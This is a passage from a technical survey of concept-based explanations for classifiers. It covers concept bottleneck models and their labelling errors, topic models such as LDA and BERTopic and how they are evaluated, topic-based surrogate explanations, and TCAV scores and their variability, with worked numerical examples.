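Class accuracy does not reveal these errors. On CelebA, where the task is to predict the person's recorded gender, the three automated models had classification F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99, slightly above the 0.96 for the model with human labels. According to Tapli and colleagues, one reason is that the concept layer in many of these systems is a matrix W_c that multiplies the image embedding f(x), and the classifier is another matrix W_f. The output W_f W_c f(x) equals W f(x) for a single matrix W, so with enough concepts the model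 can work like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever its concepts are named. Such models reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 object classes, with random strings of letters as concepts. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step into the concept layer, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

A correct concept value can also come from the wrong part of the image. Yan and colleagues located the point that contributed most to each concept's score and drew a 90 × 90 pixel window around it in a 224 × 224 image. For VLG-CBM on CUB, the window contained the annotated body part in only 22.4% of cases. Human labels for whole images raised this figure to between 36.0% and 56.2%. An image-level label shows that a bird has a yellow crown but not where the crown is, so a model can learn to predict the label from other body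 parts typical of the species.

### Naming a region that is already marked

Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, gave multimodal models the location of an object or part and asked only for its name. They tested four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, without extra training, on three datasets with annotated objects and parts. PASCAL-Part has 20 object classes and 89 part classes, LIP has 19 part classes for images of people, and ADE20K has about 3,000 labels in all for general scenes.

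The researchers cropped each region with some of its surroundings, enlarged it to 512 × 512 pixels and asked a vision-language model to choose one label from a list. In a trial on 7,847 parts, enlarging tight crops to this size raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 44.2% to 51.0%.

ADE20K's list of labels was too long for the prompt, so for this dataset the models could answer with any single word, and a text encoder matched it to the most similar label. If no label had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60, the answer counted as "unknown". The table shows the percentage of exactly correct names.

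| Model | PASCAL-Part objects | PASCAL-Part parts | LIP parts | ADE20K objects | ADE20K parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 62.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 79.2 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 14.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81.0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 88.6 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

The table leaves out LIP's object scores, which reached 99.9%, because every object in that dataset is a person and there is only one right answer.

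Even when given each part's location, the best model named only about half of the parts in PASCAL-Part and LIP. This is a serious limitation because explanations often depend on parts such as a wheel or a beak. The prompt may have made the task harder by referring to "the object inside the red box" even when the box contained a part.

The drop to 26.6% on ADE20K objects has several possible causes: there were far more labels, the method of answering changed, and exact matching can count a reasonable synonym as an error. Qwen2.5-VL's answers counted as "unknown" for only 6.6% of these objects, so about two-thirds received a wrong label, which would be indistinguishable from a correct one in a pipeline.

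Accuracy rose with model size in every column, so the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger than these, may well do better. The best evidence so far comes from a different task, checking SAM 3's masks. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for this, errors about an object's material fell by more than half but many remained, which suggests that newer models narrow the gap in fine perception but don't close it.

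### Phrases that produce bad labels

A language model can list properties of a class that no photograph shows. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in published concept lists for birds, even after the original filters had been applied. CLIP scores these phrases like any others. If the score for "rasping voice" happens to separate crows from other birds, the classifier will use it, and the explanation will include a sound as if it were visible in the photograph.

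Long generated concepts may combine several attributes, as He and colleagues point out. A high score for "long red beak and white chest" does not show which attributes matched.

Negation is unreliable because captions mostly describe what is visible, so CLIP gets little training on absence. Its embedding of "no beard" may lie close to that of "beard". On CelebA, Debole and colleagues found that "no beard" was among the most entangled concepts in the CLIP-based models, meaning that its value carried information about several other attributes. Scoring "beard" and treating a low score as absence is safer. Counting is also difficult, because computing a single similarity score for "three wheels" involves no step that counts wheels. A program can instead count the boxes that a detector returns.

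### Why rare concepts need a very accurate labeller

Long lists also contain many rare concepts, and the positive labels for these can be mostly wrong even if the labeller is good. Suppose a concept appears in 2% of 10,000 images, and the labeller has a sensitivity (recall) of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly rejects 95% of the images without the concept.

Of the 200 images with the concept, it labels 180. Of the 9,800 without it, it wrongly labels 5%, or 490. The share of positive labels that are correct is

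180 / (180 + 490) = 0.27.

So 73% of the positive training examples for this concept do not contain it. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the labeller is right on 94.9% of all images. For 90% of the positive labels to be correct at the same sensitivity, the labeller could produce only 20 false positives, which requires a specificity of 99.8%.

Common benchmarks understate this difficulty. In the four datasets of *Concepts Worth Having*, the average concept is present in 12% to 22% of images. At a prevalence of 20%, 82% of the same labeller's positive labels would be correct. In the class-based lists for Flower102 and Food101, the average concept is present in about 1% of images, and only 15% of the positive labels would be correct.

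### Ways to improve the labels

Human concept labels for a few hundred images can be more useful than automatic labels for a whole dataset. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on the human concept labels of 340 images. Its AUC was 0.92 on Shapes3D, 0.81 on CelebA, 0.80 on Derma and 0.84 on CUB. None of the three automated models did better, except VLG-CBM on CUB.

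Their own method, VH-CBM, also uses 340 images but keeps the embeddings of a model such as CLIP. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a concept's value from labelled images with similar embeddings and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. This uncertainty helps choose which concepts to annotate next. With CLIP embeddings, VH-CBM reached AUCs of 0.95, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.92 on the same datasets. A simpler method may sometimes be enough, since a plain linear classifier using embeddings from DINO, an image model trained without captions, did at least as well on CelebA and Derma.

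For a rare concept, a random sample is a poor use of the annotators' time, because at a prevalence of 2%, 340 images would contain only about seven examples. It is better for them to check images that the automatic labeller marked as positive. Checking 100 of these gives a usable estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the 20 images that the labeller missed in the example above are among the 9,330 it marked as negative.

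Using a language model for the corrections is riskier. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this on a synthetic task about robots, where one concept bottleneck model started at 84.5% accuracy. Perfect corrections of all its uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 92.0%, and expert corrections raised it to 86.0%, but corrections by a language model lowered it to 83.6%.

Annotating regions helps a model use evidence from the right part of an image. Yan and colleagues trained a model called EA-CBM using concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images (200 photographs for CUB). Its evidence fell in or near the right region in 67.9% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. But its concept predictions were less accurate than with full annotation, with an mAP on CUB of 23.0 compared with 32.0 when all training images were annotated.

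A detector can provide a second check without further annotation. If a detector with the same error rates has to confirm each positive label in the rare-concept example, 162 correct labels and about 25 false ones remain, so 87% are correct. This assumes that the two models make unrelated errors. In practice, both may well mislabel an object that resembles the concept. A detector also cannot confirm a concept that has no outline.

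The remaining option is to discard concepts that the labeller handles badly. He et al. start from common English words and drop those that match few images in a large unlabelled collection. They also remove phrases that contain a class name, since these would reveal the class. Tapli et al. test a whole list before training by measuring how evenly an image's scores spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. Their measure is entropy, which is ln 100 = 4.61 for an even spread and lower when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, a relevant list had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.57 for a list of random strings.

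On CUB, the same test gave 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.55 for random strings, so it barely distinguished the two. A strict filter of this kind could remove properties that separate one bird from another. An explanation should therefore list any discarded concepts, because the classifier may still depend on them.

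## Extracting themes from text with topic models and language models

Unlike an object in an image, a theme in a text has no outline, and different writers express it in different words. One restaurant review may complain about poor service by describing a rude waiter, while another mentions an hour's wait for the bill. Topic models are traditionally used to extract such concepts. They find recurring themes in a collection of documents and estimate how much of each theme a document contains. Like object detectors, they don't need access to the classifier being explained. But most topic models return lists of words, so a person or a language model still has to name the themes.

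### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, treat each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A "service" topic would give "waiter" and "rude" high probabilities and "garlic" a tiny one. The model assumes that documents arise as follows:

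1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the proportions tend to spread over the topics.
2. For each word position, draw a topic according to these proportions.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution.

The probability of finding a given word at any position is therefore a sum over the topics:

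p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document).

Suppose a review is 0.7 food and 0.3 service, and "waiter" has a probability of 0.001 in the food topic and 0.05 in the service topic. The probability of "waiter" in this review is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0157. The service topic accounts for 0.015 of that, so if "waiter" appears, the chance that it came from the service topic is 0.015/0.0157, or 96%.

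Nobody writes reviews this way, but the assumption gives an algorithm something to reverse. It sees only the words and has to infer both the topics and the proportions. A common method is Gibbs sampling, which first assigns every word in the collection to a random topic and then revisits the words one at a time. For each word it ignores the current assignment and draws a new topic k with a probability proportional to

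(n_dk + α) × (n_kw + β) / (n_k + Vβ).

Here n_dk is the number of other words in the document that currently belong to topic k. Across the whole collection, n_kw is the number of times this word belongs to topic k, and n_k is the total number of words in the topic. V is the vocabulary size, and β is a small constant that keeps unseen words from having zero probability. A topic is a likely choice if it is already common in this document and accounts for many uses of this word.

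For example, a review contains "waiter" and 20 other words, 14 assigned to food and 6 to service. Across the collection, the food topic has 100,000 words, including 100 occurrences of "waiter", and the service topic has 40,000, including 2,000. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, food gets a weight of 14.1 × 0.0010 = 0.014 and service gets 6.1 × 0.0499 = 0.305. The algorithm assigns "waiter" to service with a probability of about 96%, even though most of the review is about food. After many passes over the collection, the topics become fairly stable, and the share of a document's words assigned to each topic gives the document's topic proportions.

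LDA ignores word order, so it represents "The food was good but the service was bad" and "The service was good but the food was bad" identically. This is a serious limitation if the classifier being explained predicts sentiment. Blei and colleagues also make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in describing word probabilities. Researchers need to test separately whether a topic matches a concept that people recognise.

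### Clustering embeddings and prompting language models

LDA can learn that "waiter" and "server" are related only if they occur in similar documents in the collection. BERTopic uses embeddings from a language model, which already reflect such similarities. It embeds each document, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels isolated documents as outliers. It then describes each cluster by the words that are frequent in it and rare in the others.

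Standard BERTopic puts each document into one cluster, so it would assign the review above only to a food topic. Clustering smaller pieces of text can fix this. Tan and D'Souza (2025), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, split the abstracts of agricultural papers into sentences before fitting their models, so that one abstract could have several topics.

LDA and BERTopic can find different concepts in the same data, so an explanation built on only one of them may miss some. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied both to Reddit discussions about education. Four of LDA's 18 topics, including worries about losing jobs to AI, had no counterpart among BERTopic's 11. BERTopic separated posts about the law degree called an LLM from posts about large language models, which LDA could not do because it treats "LLM" as the same word in both.

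The newest approach uses a language model to propose topics and assign them to documents. TopicGPT prompts the model with sample documents and the topics found so far, has it add a topic when none fits, and merges near-duplicates. The model then assigns topics to each document and quotes supporting text. LLooM condenses documents into short points, clusters the points, and has the model write a concept for each cluster and a criterion for deciding whether a text matches it.

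*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) follows a similar procedure on 214,646 claims, far too many for one prompt. GPT-4o proposed topics for 15 random batches of 5,000 claims, merged the lists and assigned each claim to at most one topic. Eight topics covered 91.5% of the claims.

LDA suits long documents that mix several themes, particularly if the explanation needs graded weights or has to show which words belong to a theme. BERTopic is better for short texts that each deal with one thing. Prompting a language model is the most convenient way to get concepts that take a phrase to define, such as "complains about the waiting time". However, the model has to read every document, and its assignments are usually yes-or-no instead of proportions.

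### What the user has to choose

The number of topics has the most visible effect. With ten topics, everything about staff might fall under "service", while with fifty, rudeness and waiting times might each get a topic. An explanation based on the ten-topic model cannot show that a classifier reacts to rudeness but not to waiting. In BERTopic, the user controls the number of topics indirectly, by setting HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size.

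No reliable rule exists for choosing the number of topics. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, compared models with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics on philosophy of science articles. For most methods, people found the topics clearer when there were fewer, but for LDA the largest model did better than the smallest. They recommend fewer topics for mapping a whole field and more for narrow themes. To explain a classifier, it seems sensible to start with more topics than the explanation will show and merge those that people cannot tell apart.

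Preprocessing determines which words the model can use. Many pipelines remove "stop words", which are frequent words assumed to carry little meaning. Standard lists often include "not", so a pipeline that uses such a list cannot distinguish "not clean" from "clean". Preprocessing often removes exclamation marks and ratings such as "2/5" as well. If a sentiment classifier depends on these, the explanation will lack a concept for them.

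LDA's results also depend on α and β, as *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) points out, and on the random seed, since Gibbs sampling begins with random assignments. One run may produce a single "service" topic and another may split it in two, which also splits its apparent importance. Tan and D'Souza ran every configuration ten times for this reason. Someone building an explanation should also run the model several times and be wary of any topic that appears in only one run.

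### Do people recognise the topics?

Researchers originally judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to documents it has not seen. But a model can predict words well with topics that make no sense to a reader, so *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word intruder test. People see the five most probable words of a topic, shuffled with one word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and try to pick out the intruder. It is easy to spot "garlic" in "waiter, staff, rude, garlic, bill, slow". If the topic is incoherent, people can only guess and will be right about one time in six.

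Chang and colleagues tested three models on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually had the best likelihood but did worst when people evaluated it. The researchers also devised a topic intruder test, in which people see the beginning of a document and four topics, then pick the topic that does not belong to the document.

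Since human tests are expensive, most researchers switched to automatic coherence scores. The usual one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures whether a topic's top words occur near each other in a reference collection more often than chance would predict. For two words a and b it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the probability that both occur in the same short stretch of text. The result is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. If "waiter" and "tip" each occur in 1% of stretches and together in 0.1%, the score is log 10 / log 1,000, or 0.33. The topic's score combines all pairs of its top words.

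*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models that claimed better coherence and found that none had carried out a systematic human evaluation. In the paper's own experiment, a neural model called D-VAE scored clearly higher on NPMI than LDA and another neural model. People found intruders more easily in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. In simulated comparisons between models, about a fifth of the significant differences found with even the best automatic scores did not appear in the human judgments.

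One reason for the mismatch is that obscure words tend to appear only with each other, which raises their coherence scores. People were familiar with the words in LDA's topics over 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for D-VAE. A D-VAE topic made up of abbreviations from company earnings reports had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. An LDA topic about city government had an NPMI of only 0.09, but everyone found the intruder word.

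The intruder test can also give a low score to an accurate topic. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic that began "bedroom, room, bath, taxes", although the topic accurately describes the property listings in the *New York Times*. A classifier that detects property listings might well use this theme, so a low score is a reason to read some of a topic's documents before discarding it.

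More recent results confirm that coherence scores and intruder detection can disagree. Prouteau and colleagues had philosophy students judge six topic models. Top2Vec, which clusters embeddings much as BERTopic does, had the highest coherence scores (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found only 69% of its intruders. They found 90% of BERTopic's, although its coherence scores were lower (0.52 to 0.62). In a second test, the students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this test, so its topics may be easy to tell apart even when the words within them do not fit together well.

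### Do the topics fit the documents?

A topic model can produce a clear list of words for a topic and still assign the topic to the wrong documents. The assignment matters more for an explanation, because it determines which reviews count as being about service. *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) tests the assignment in three steps. An annotator sees seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for it. The annotator then rates from 1 to 5 how well each of seven other documents fits the label, and ranks these documents by how typical they are. The topic model does well if its weights put the documents in a similar order.

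They applied the test to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress, using three models with 50 topics each: the Mallet implementation of LDA, a neural topic model that uses sentence embeddings, and BERTopic. Annotators judged eight topics per model on each dataset. On Wikipedia, the weights from LDA, the oldest of the three methods, agreed best with the annotators' judgments. The neural model came second and BERTopic last. In several topics, BERTopic ranked the documents in roughly the reverse of the annotators' order.

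This need not contradict BERTopic's success in the study by Prouteau and colleagues, because the intruder test evaluates only words. Assigning each document to a single cluster can produce clear word lists and still leave out documents that are partly about the topic. Tan and D'Souza also found that BERTopic's high coherence came partly from top words that repeated the same idea, which is another reason to be careful with the method.

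Annotators' fit ratings agreed much less on the bills than on Wikipedia, with a Krippendorff's α (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.55 to 0.71. One person labelled an LDA topic "Individual Protection Laws", while another labelled the same topic "Labor Laws and Protections". Readers who saw different names in an explanation would get different ideas of what the classifier responds to.

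ProxAnn automates the test by replacing the annotator with a language model. The better models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the small Llama 3.1 8B was usually a poor substitute. NPMI was again almost useless for ranking topics. Its correlation with the human ranking, based on the fit ratings, was −0.15 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the bills. ProxAnn's rankings were better, but nearly all their correlations with the human ranking were below 0.5.

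Different language models can rate the same topics differently. Tan and D'Souza used three open models to identify which of a topic's ten top words were irrelevant to a document. For BERTopic with 50 topics on a collection of newsgroup posts, Mistral marked an average of 4.9 words as irrelevant and Qwen marked 9.8. Anyone using a language model as a judge should first compare its ratings with human ratings on a sample from the same collection.

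There is less evidence on topics that language models generate. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites an evaluation by TopicGPT's developers, Pham and colleagues, in which TopicGPT outperformed LDA and BERTopic. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites another study in which LDA had better coherence but the language models' scores were more stable. Coherence tracks human judgment poorly, so the second result is weak evidence of which topics people would prefer. The ProxAnn study excluded TopicGPT and LLooM because they do not provide the weights that its test requires. For now, it is safest to check a sample of the topic assignments by hand, as with concept labels for images.

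### From topics to an explanation of a classifier

The simplest way to turn topics into an explanation is to fit a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the topic proportions. This regression is a surrogate, a simple function that tries to reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation alone. For a sentiment classifier and a collection with the topics food, service and price, it might be

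logit of "positive" ≈ 0.5 + 1.2 × food − 2.0 × service.

For the review with 0.7 food and 0.3 service, this predicts 0.5 + 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.74, and service appears to contribute −0.60. Price has no term because the proportions add up to one, so the other weights express differences from price. Taking food as the reference instead gives 1.7 − 3.2 × service − 1.2 × price. The prediction is still 0.74, but the contribution of service is now −0.96. These contributions are hard to interpret without knowing the reference topic, so the explanation has to name it.

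Researchers should also test a surrogate on new reviews. If it predicts the classifier's logits badly, the topics miss most of what determines the classifier's output. But even a surrogate that predicts well may rely on topics that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on words such as "terrible" and "delicious", and guests who write about service usually complain. The regression will give the service topic a negative weight even though the word "waiter" has no effect on the classifier.

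Effects can also cancel out, as in the global score of Tokas and colleagues. If half of the remarks about service are praise and half are complaints, the weight of "service" may be close to zero, so "slow service" and "friendly service" are more useful concepts. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) uses a language model to extract topics from employees' reviews of companies, and includes consistency of polarity among its measures of topic quality for this reason.

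Changing the text is a more direct test. Topic proportions can't be edited directly because they only summarise the words, but one can delete the words or sentences that LDA assigns to service and run the classifier again. If deleting "waiter" and "staff" leaves the score unchanged while deleting "terrible" raises it, the classifier was reacting to the judgment rather than the theme. However, deletion can leave broken sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and these may account for part of the change in score. A language model can instead rewrite the review without the remarks about service, provided it changes nothing else. The benchmarks CEBaB and LIBERTy provide edited texts for checking estimates of a concept's effect on a model's output.

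### Fitting the topics to the classifier's predictions

ProToMEx brings the classifier's output into the topic model itself. Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, developed it for tables of data, such as loan applications, instead of text. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on many inputs and record the predicted labels.
2. Divide each feature's values into intervals and turn every input into a "document" whose words are entries such as "income in the lowest interval". Values that are common for the predicted class appear several times.
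3. Add the predicted label to the document as another word, also repeated.
4. Fit LDA to these documents.

A topic that gives high probabilities to "loan rejected", low income and high debt then describes one typical pattern behind rejections. Another topic might combine rejection with unstable employment. These topics form the global explanation. To explain a single prediction, ProToMEx converts the input and its predicted label into a document and reports that document's topics. This can separate two reasons for the same decision, which a plain ranking of features would mix together.

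Georgara and colleagues tested ProToMEx on small neural networks. On artificial data with known patterns, the similarity between the topics and the true patterns ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. On four public datasets, they compared it with two standard methods that score individual features: LIME, which fits a linear model around one input, and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features. Preparing the topic model took between 6 seconds and 2 minutes. After that, ProToMEx needed about a thousandth of a second per explanation, which was 19 to 30 times faster than LIME and hundreds to thousands of times faster than SHAP.

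The evidence that the explanations are good is less convincing. The researchers counted how many of the features that SHAP identifies as influential were missing from ProToMEx's topics. But the topics include most of the features in the data, so even a random list of the same length would contain many of the influential ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported averages and counts.

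| Dataset | Features in the data | Influential according to SHAP | Listed by ProToMEx | Missed by ProToMEx | Missed by a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 14 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Lung cancer | 15 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Air quality | 10 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

ProToMEx missed fewer features than a random list would only on the loan data. SHAP is an approximation, so this does not prove that the topics are wrong, but it gives little reason to trust them. The paper also has no user study, although readability is the main argument for using topics.

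The same idea could easily be applied to text, which already consists of words, but Georgara and colleagues did not test this. Adding the predicted label still doesn't show which features influence the classifier, because LDA groups things that occur together. A feature may accompany the label "loan rejected" without influencing the classifier, just as asphalt accompanies police vans.

### Learning concepts together with the prediction

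A topic model finds themes in a collection of texts, but its training doesn't ensure that the classifier uses those themes. One response is to build a new classifier that learns concepts as it learns to classify and must base its predictions on them. Two systems, from 2019 and 2021, show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) selects an excerpt of 3 to 10 words for each of ten unnamed concepts and determines whether the excerpt shows that the concept is present. A linear classifier predicts the class from these ten yes-or-no values alone. To keep the concepts distinct, a second classifier learns to tell which concept an excerpt belongs to, and EDUCE is trained to make this easy.

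On a collection of news articles, EDUCE was 87.5% accurate, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary network that uses the full text. A newly trained classifier matched EDUCE's excerpts to the right concept 78% of the time. Without the extra training objective, this figure fell to 31%, while EDUCE's accuracy rose to 88.2%. A model can therefore predict well from concepts that are hard to tell apart, much like the image classifiers that worked with random strings as concept names.

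Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, criticise EDUCE for its low accuracy and doubt that its concepts are interpretable. Their model, ConRAT, also selects one excerpt per concept and ignores concepts that the text does not mention. It then makes a prediction from each remaining excerpt and adds up the predictions using learned weights. Two penalties discourage excerpts that overlap or resemble each other.

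ConRAT was trained on beer reviews using only the overall rating. The five most distinct of its ten concepts were then matched by hand to five aspects, such as aroma and taste. Using 20-word excerpts, ConRAT achieved an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 44.9 out of 100 when compared with passages that people had marked for each aspect. The best competing method scored 34.8, even though it was trained separately on the ratings for each aspect. ConRAT predicted the overall rating with an accuracy of 91.4%, the same as a network that read the whole review.

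With an F1 score of 44.9, many excerpts still missed the passages people had marked. Starting with 20 concepts instead of 10 lowered the score to 32.8. Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that nothing stops ConRAT from using spurious correlations. Its predictor also takes the words of each excerpt as input, so an excerpt filed under "aroma" can influence the rating through a remark about taste. EDUCE avoids this problem because its final classifier receives only whether each concept is present.

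Like the concept bottleneck models for images, both systems replace the classifier instead of explaining one that is already in use.

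## Testing a concept that the user supplies: TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) explains a trained classifier using a concept that the user defines with example images, such as photographs of stripes. It finds a direction for the concept in a layer's activation space and measures whether moving an activation in this direction raises the logit of a class, such as "zebra". The classifier does not need to have been trained on labels for the concept, but the user needs access to its activations and gradients.

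### From example images to a score

Kim and colleagues test a concept as follows:

1. Choose a class k and a layer. Collect images that show the concept, and random images as counterexamples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector (CAV), written v, which points towards the concept images.
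4. For each image of class k, compute the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activation moves along v.
5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of these images with a positive sensitivity.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

If h(x) is the activation for image x, and g_k is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the logit of class k, the sensitivity is

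S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v,

and the score is

TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k).

Suppose a layer has only two units, the CAV for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class "zebra" contains five images.

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 | −0.2 |
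| (0, 3) | 0 + 2.4 | 2.4 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 |
| (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 | 0.2 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means that stripes raise the zebra logit in 80% of the images, but the score doesn't measure by how much. The image with a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as the one with 2.4, and a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image would score 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. The average sensitivity here is 1.08, and reporting it next to the score takes no extra computation.

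The repetition in step 6 is necessary because even a random set of images yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test and keep a concept only if the test rejects the hypothesis that its average score is 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly removed it.

The test is easy to pass, though. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500, or 0.0045. An average of 0.52 would then pass easily, even though the concept raises the logit in barely more than half of the images. The test also cannot detect a problem with the concept images, because they stay the same in every run.

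To compare similar concepts, the user can train a relative CAV by replacing the random images with images of the alternatives. For "striped", the counterexamples might be dotted and meshed textures, so that the CAV represents stripes specifically rather than patterns in general. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. A relative score depends on the alternatives, so "striped" might score high against "dotted" and low against "zigzagged".

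### Evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses

On GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, many results matched expectations. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Other results suggested bias, such as the high score of the concept "female" for the class "apron". With only 30 images per concept, "arms" was the most important of the concepts tested for dumbbells. This agrees with earlier work, where images generated to excite the dumbbell unit showed an arm attached. Plausible results like these are weak evidence that the scores are correct, because a user may also accept a wrong score if it sounds plausible.

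A better test requires a network whose behaviour is known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions were reliable for some networks and often wrong for others. They then removed the captions to find out what each network had learned. A network should remain accurate only if it had relied on the picture rather than the caption.

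By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. This is good evidence that TCAV works when the concepts are easy to separate, because a picture and a caption at the bottom of it have little in common, unlike "stripes" and "black and white".

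The study in which saliency maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time used two of these networks. Fifty people saw images with their maps and rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. They reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers did not show TCAV scores to any participants, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but not that people understand TCAV better.

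*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on that point. In the study, 125 people saw explanations made up of weighted concepts, a different format from TCAV scores, and tried to pick a network's output from four classes. Participants who saw eight concepts were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw only example images of each class. Longer explanations did not help. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had to check eight, but only 56.8% when they had to check 32.

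Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the concepts doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe stage had a fairly high score. This may explain why the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight, but the researchers did not retrain it to check whether this would reduce the errors.

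### Borderline images and random sets

TCAV scores vary from run to run because each run uses different random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so using ten times as many images cuts the variance to about a tenth. Experiments with images, text, tables and vision-language models confirmed this.

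However, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling in most of these experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the example above, turning the CAV by 7 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), changes the last image's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.24. Only that sign changes, but the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, even a tiny error in the CAV decides its sign, so using more random images does not make the sign more stable.

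The variance of a TCAV score averaged over s independent runs falls in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among several runs to get a stable score. Someone who needs a stable CAV, for instance to steer a network along it, should use all the images in a single run.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer changing the score to splitting the supply, because splitting makes each CAV less accurate. α-TCAV gives each image the value Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α controls how steeply the value rises. With α = 1, the example scores 0.76 before the CAV turns and 0.72 afterwards.

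Assuming normally distributed data, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which a single CAV gives the same expected score as averaging over several, with no more variance. The two recommendations are compatible because the original score still needs averaging over several runs, while α-TCAV makes better use of a single accurate CAV. Both make results more reproducible, which matters when a method ranks concepts by their TCAV scores, as ACE does. But a CAV can give a very stable score even when it represents something other than the intended concept.

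### Layers that disagree

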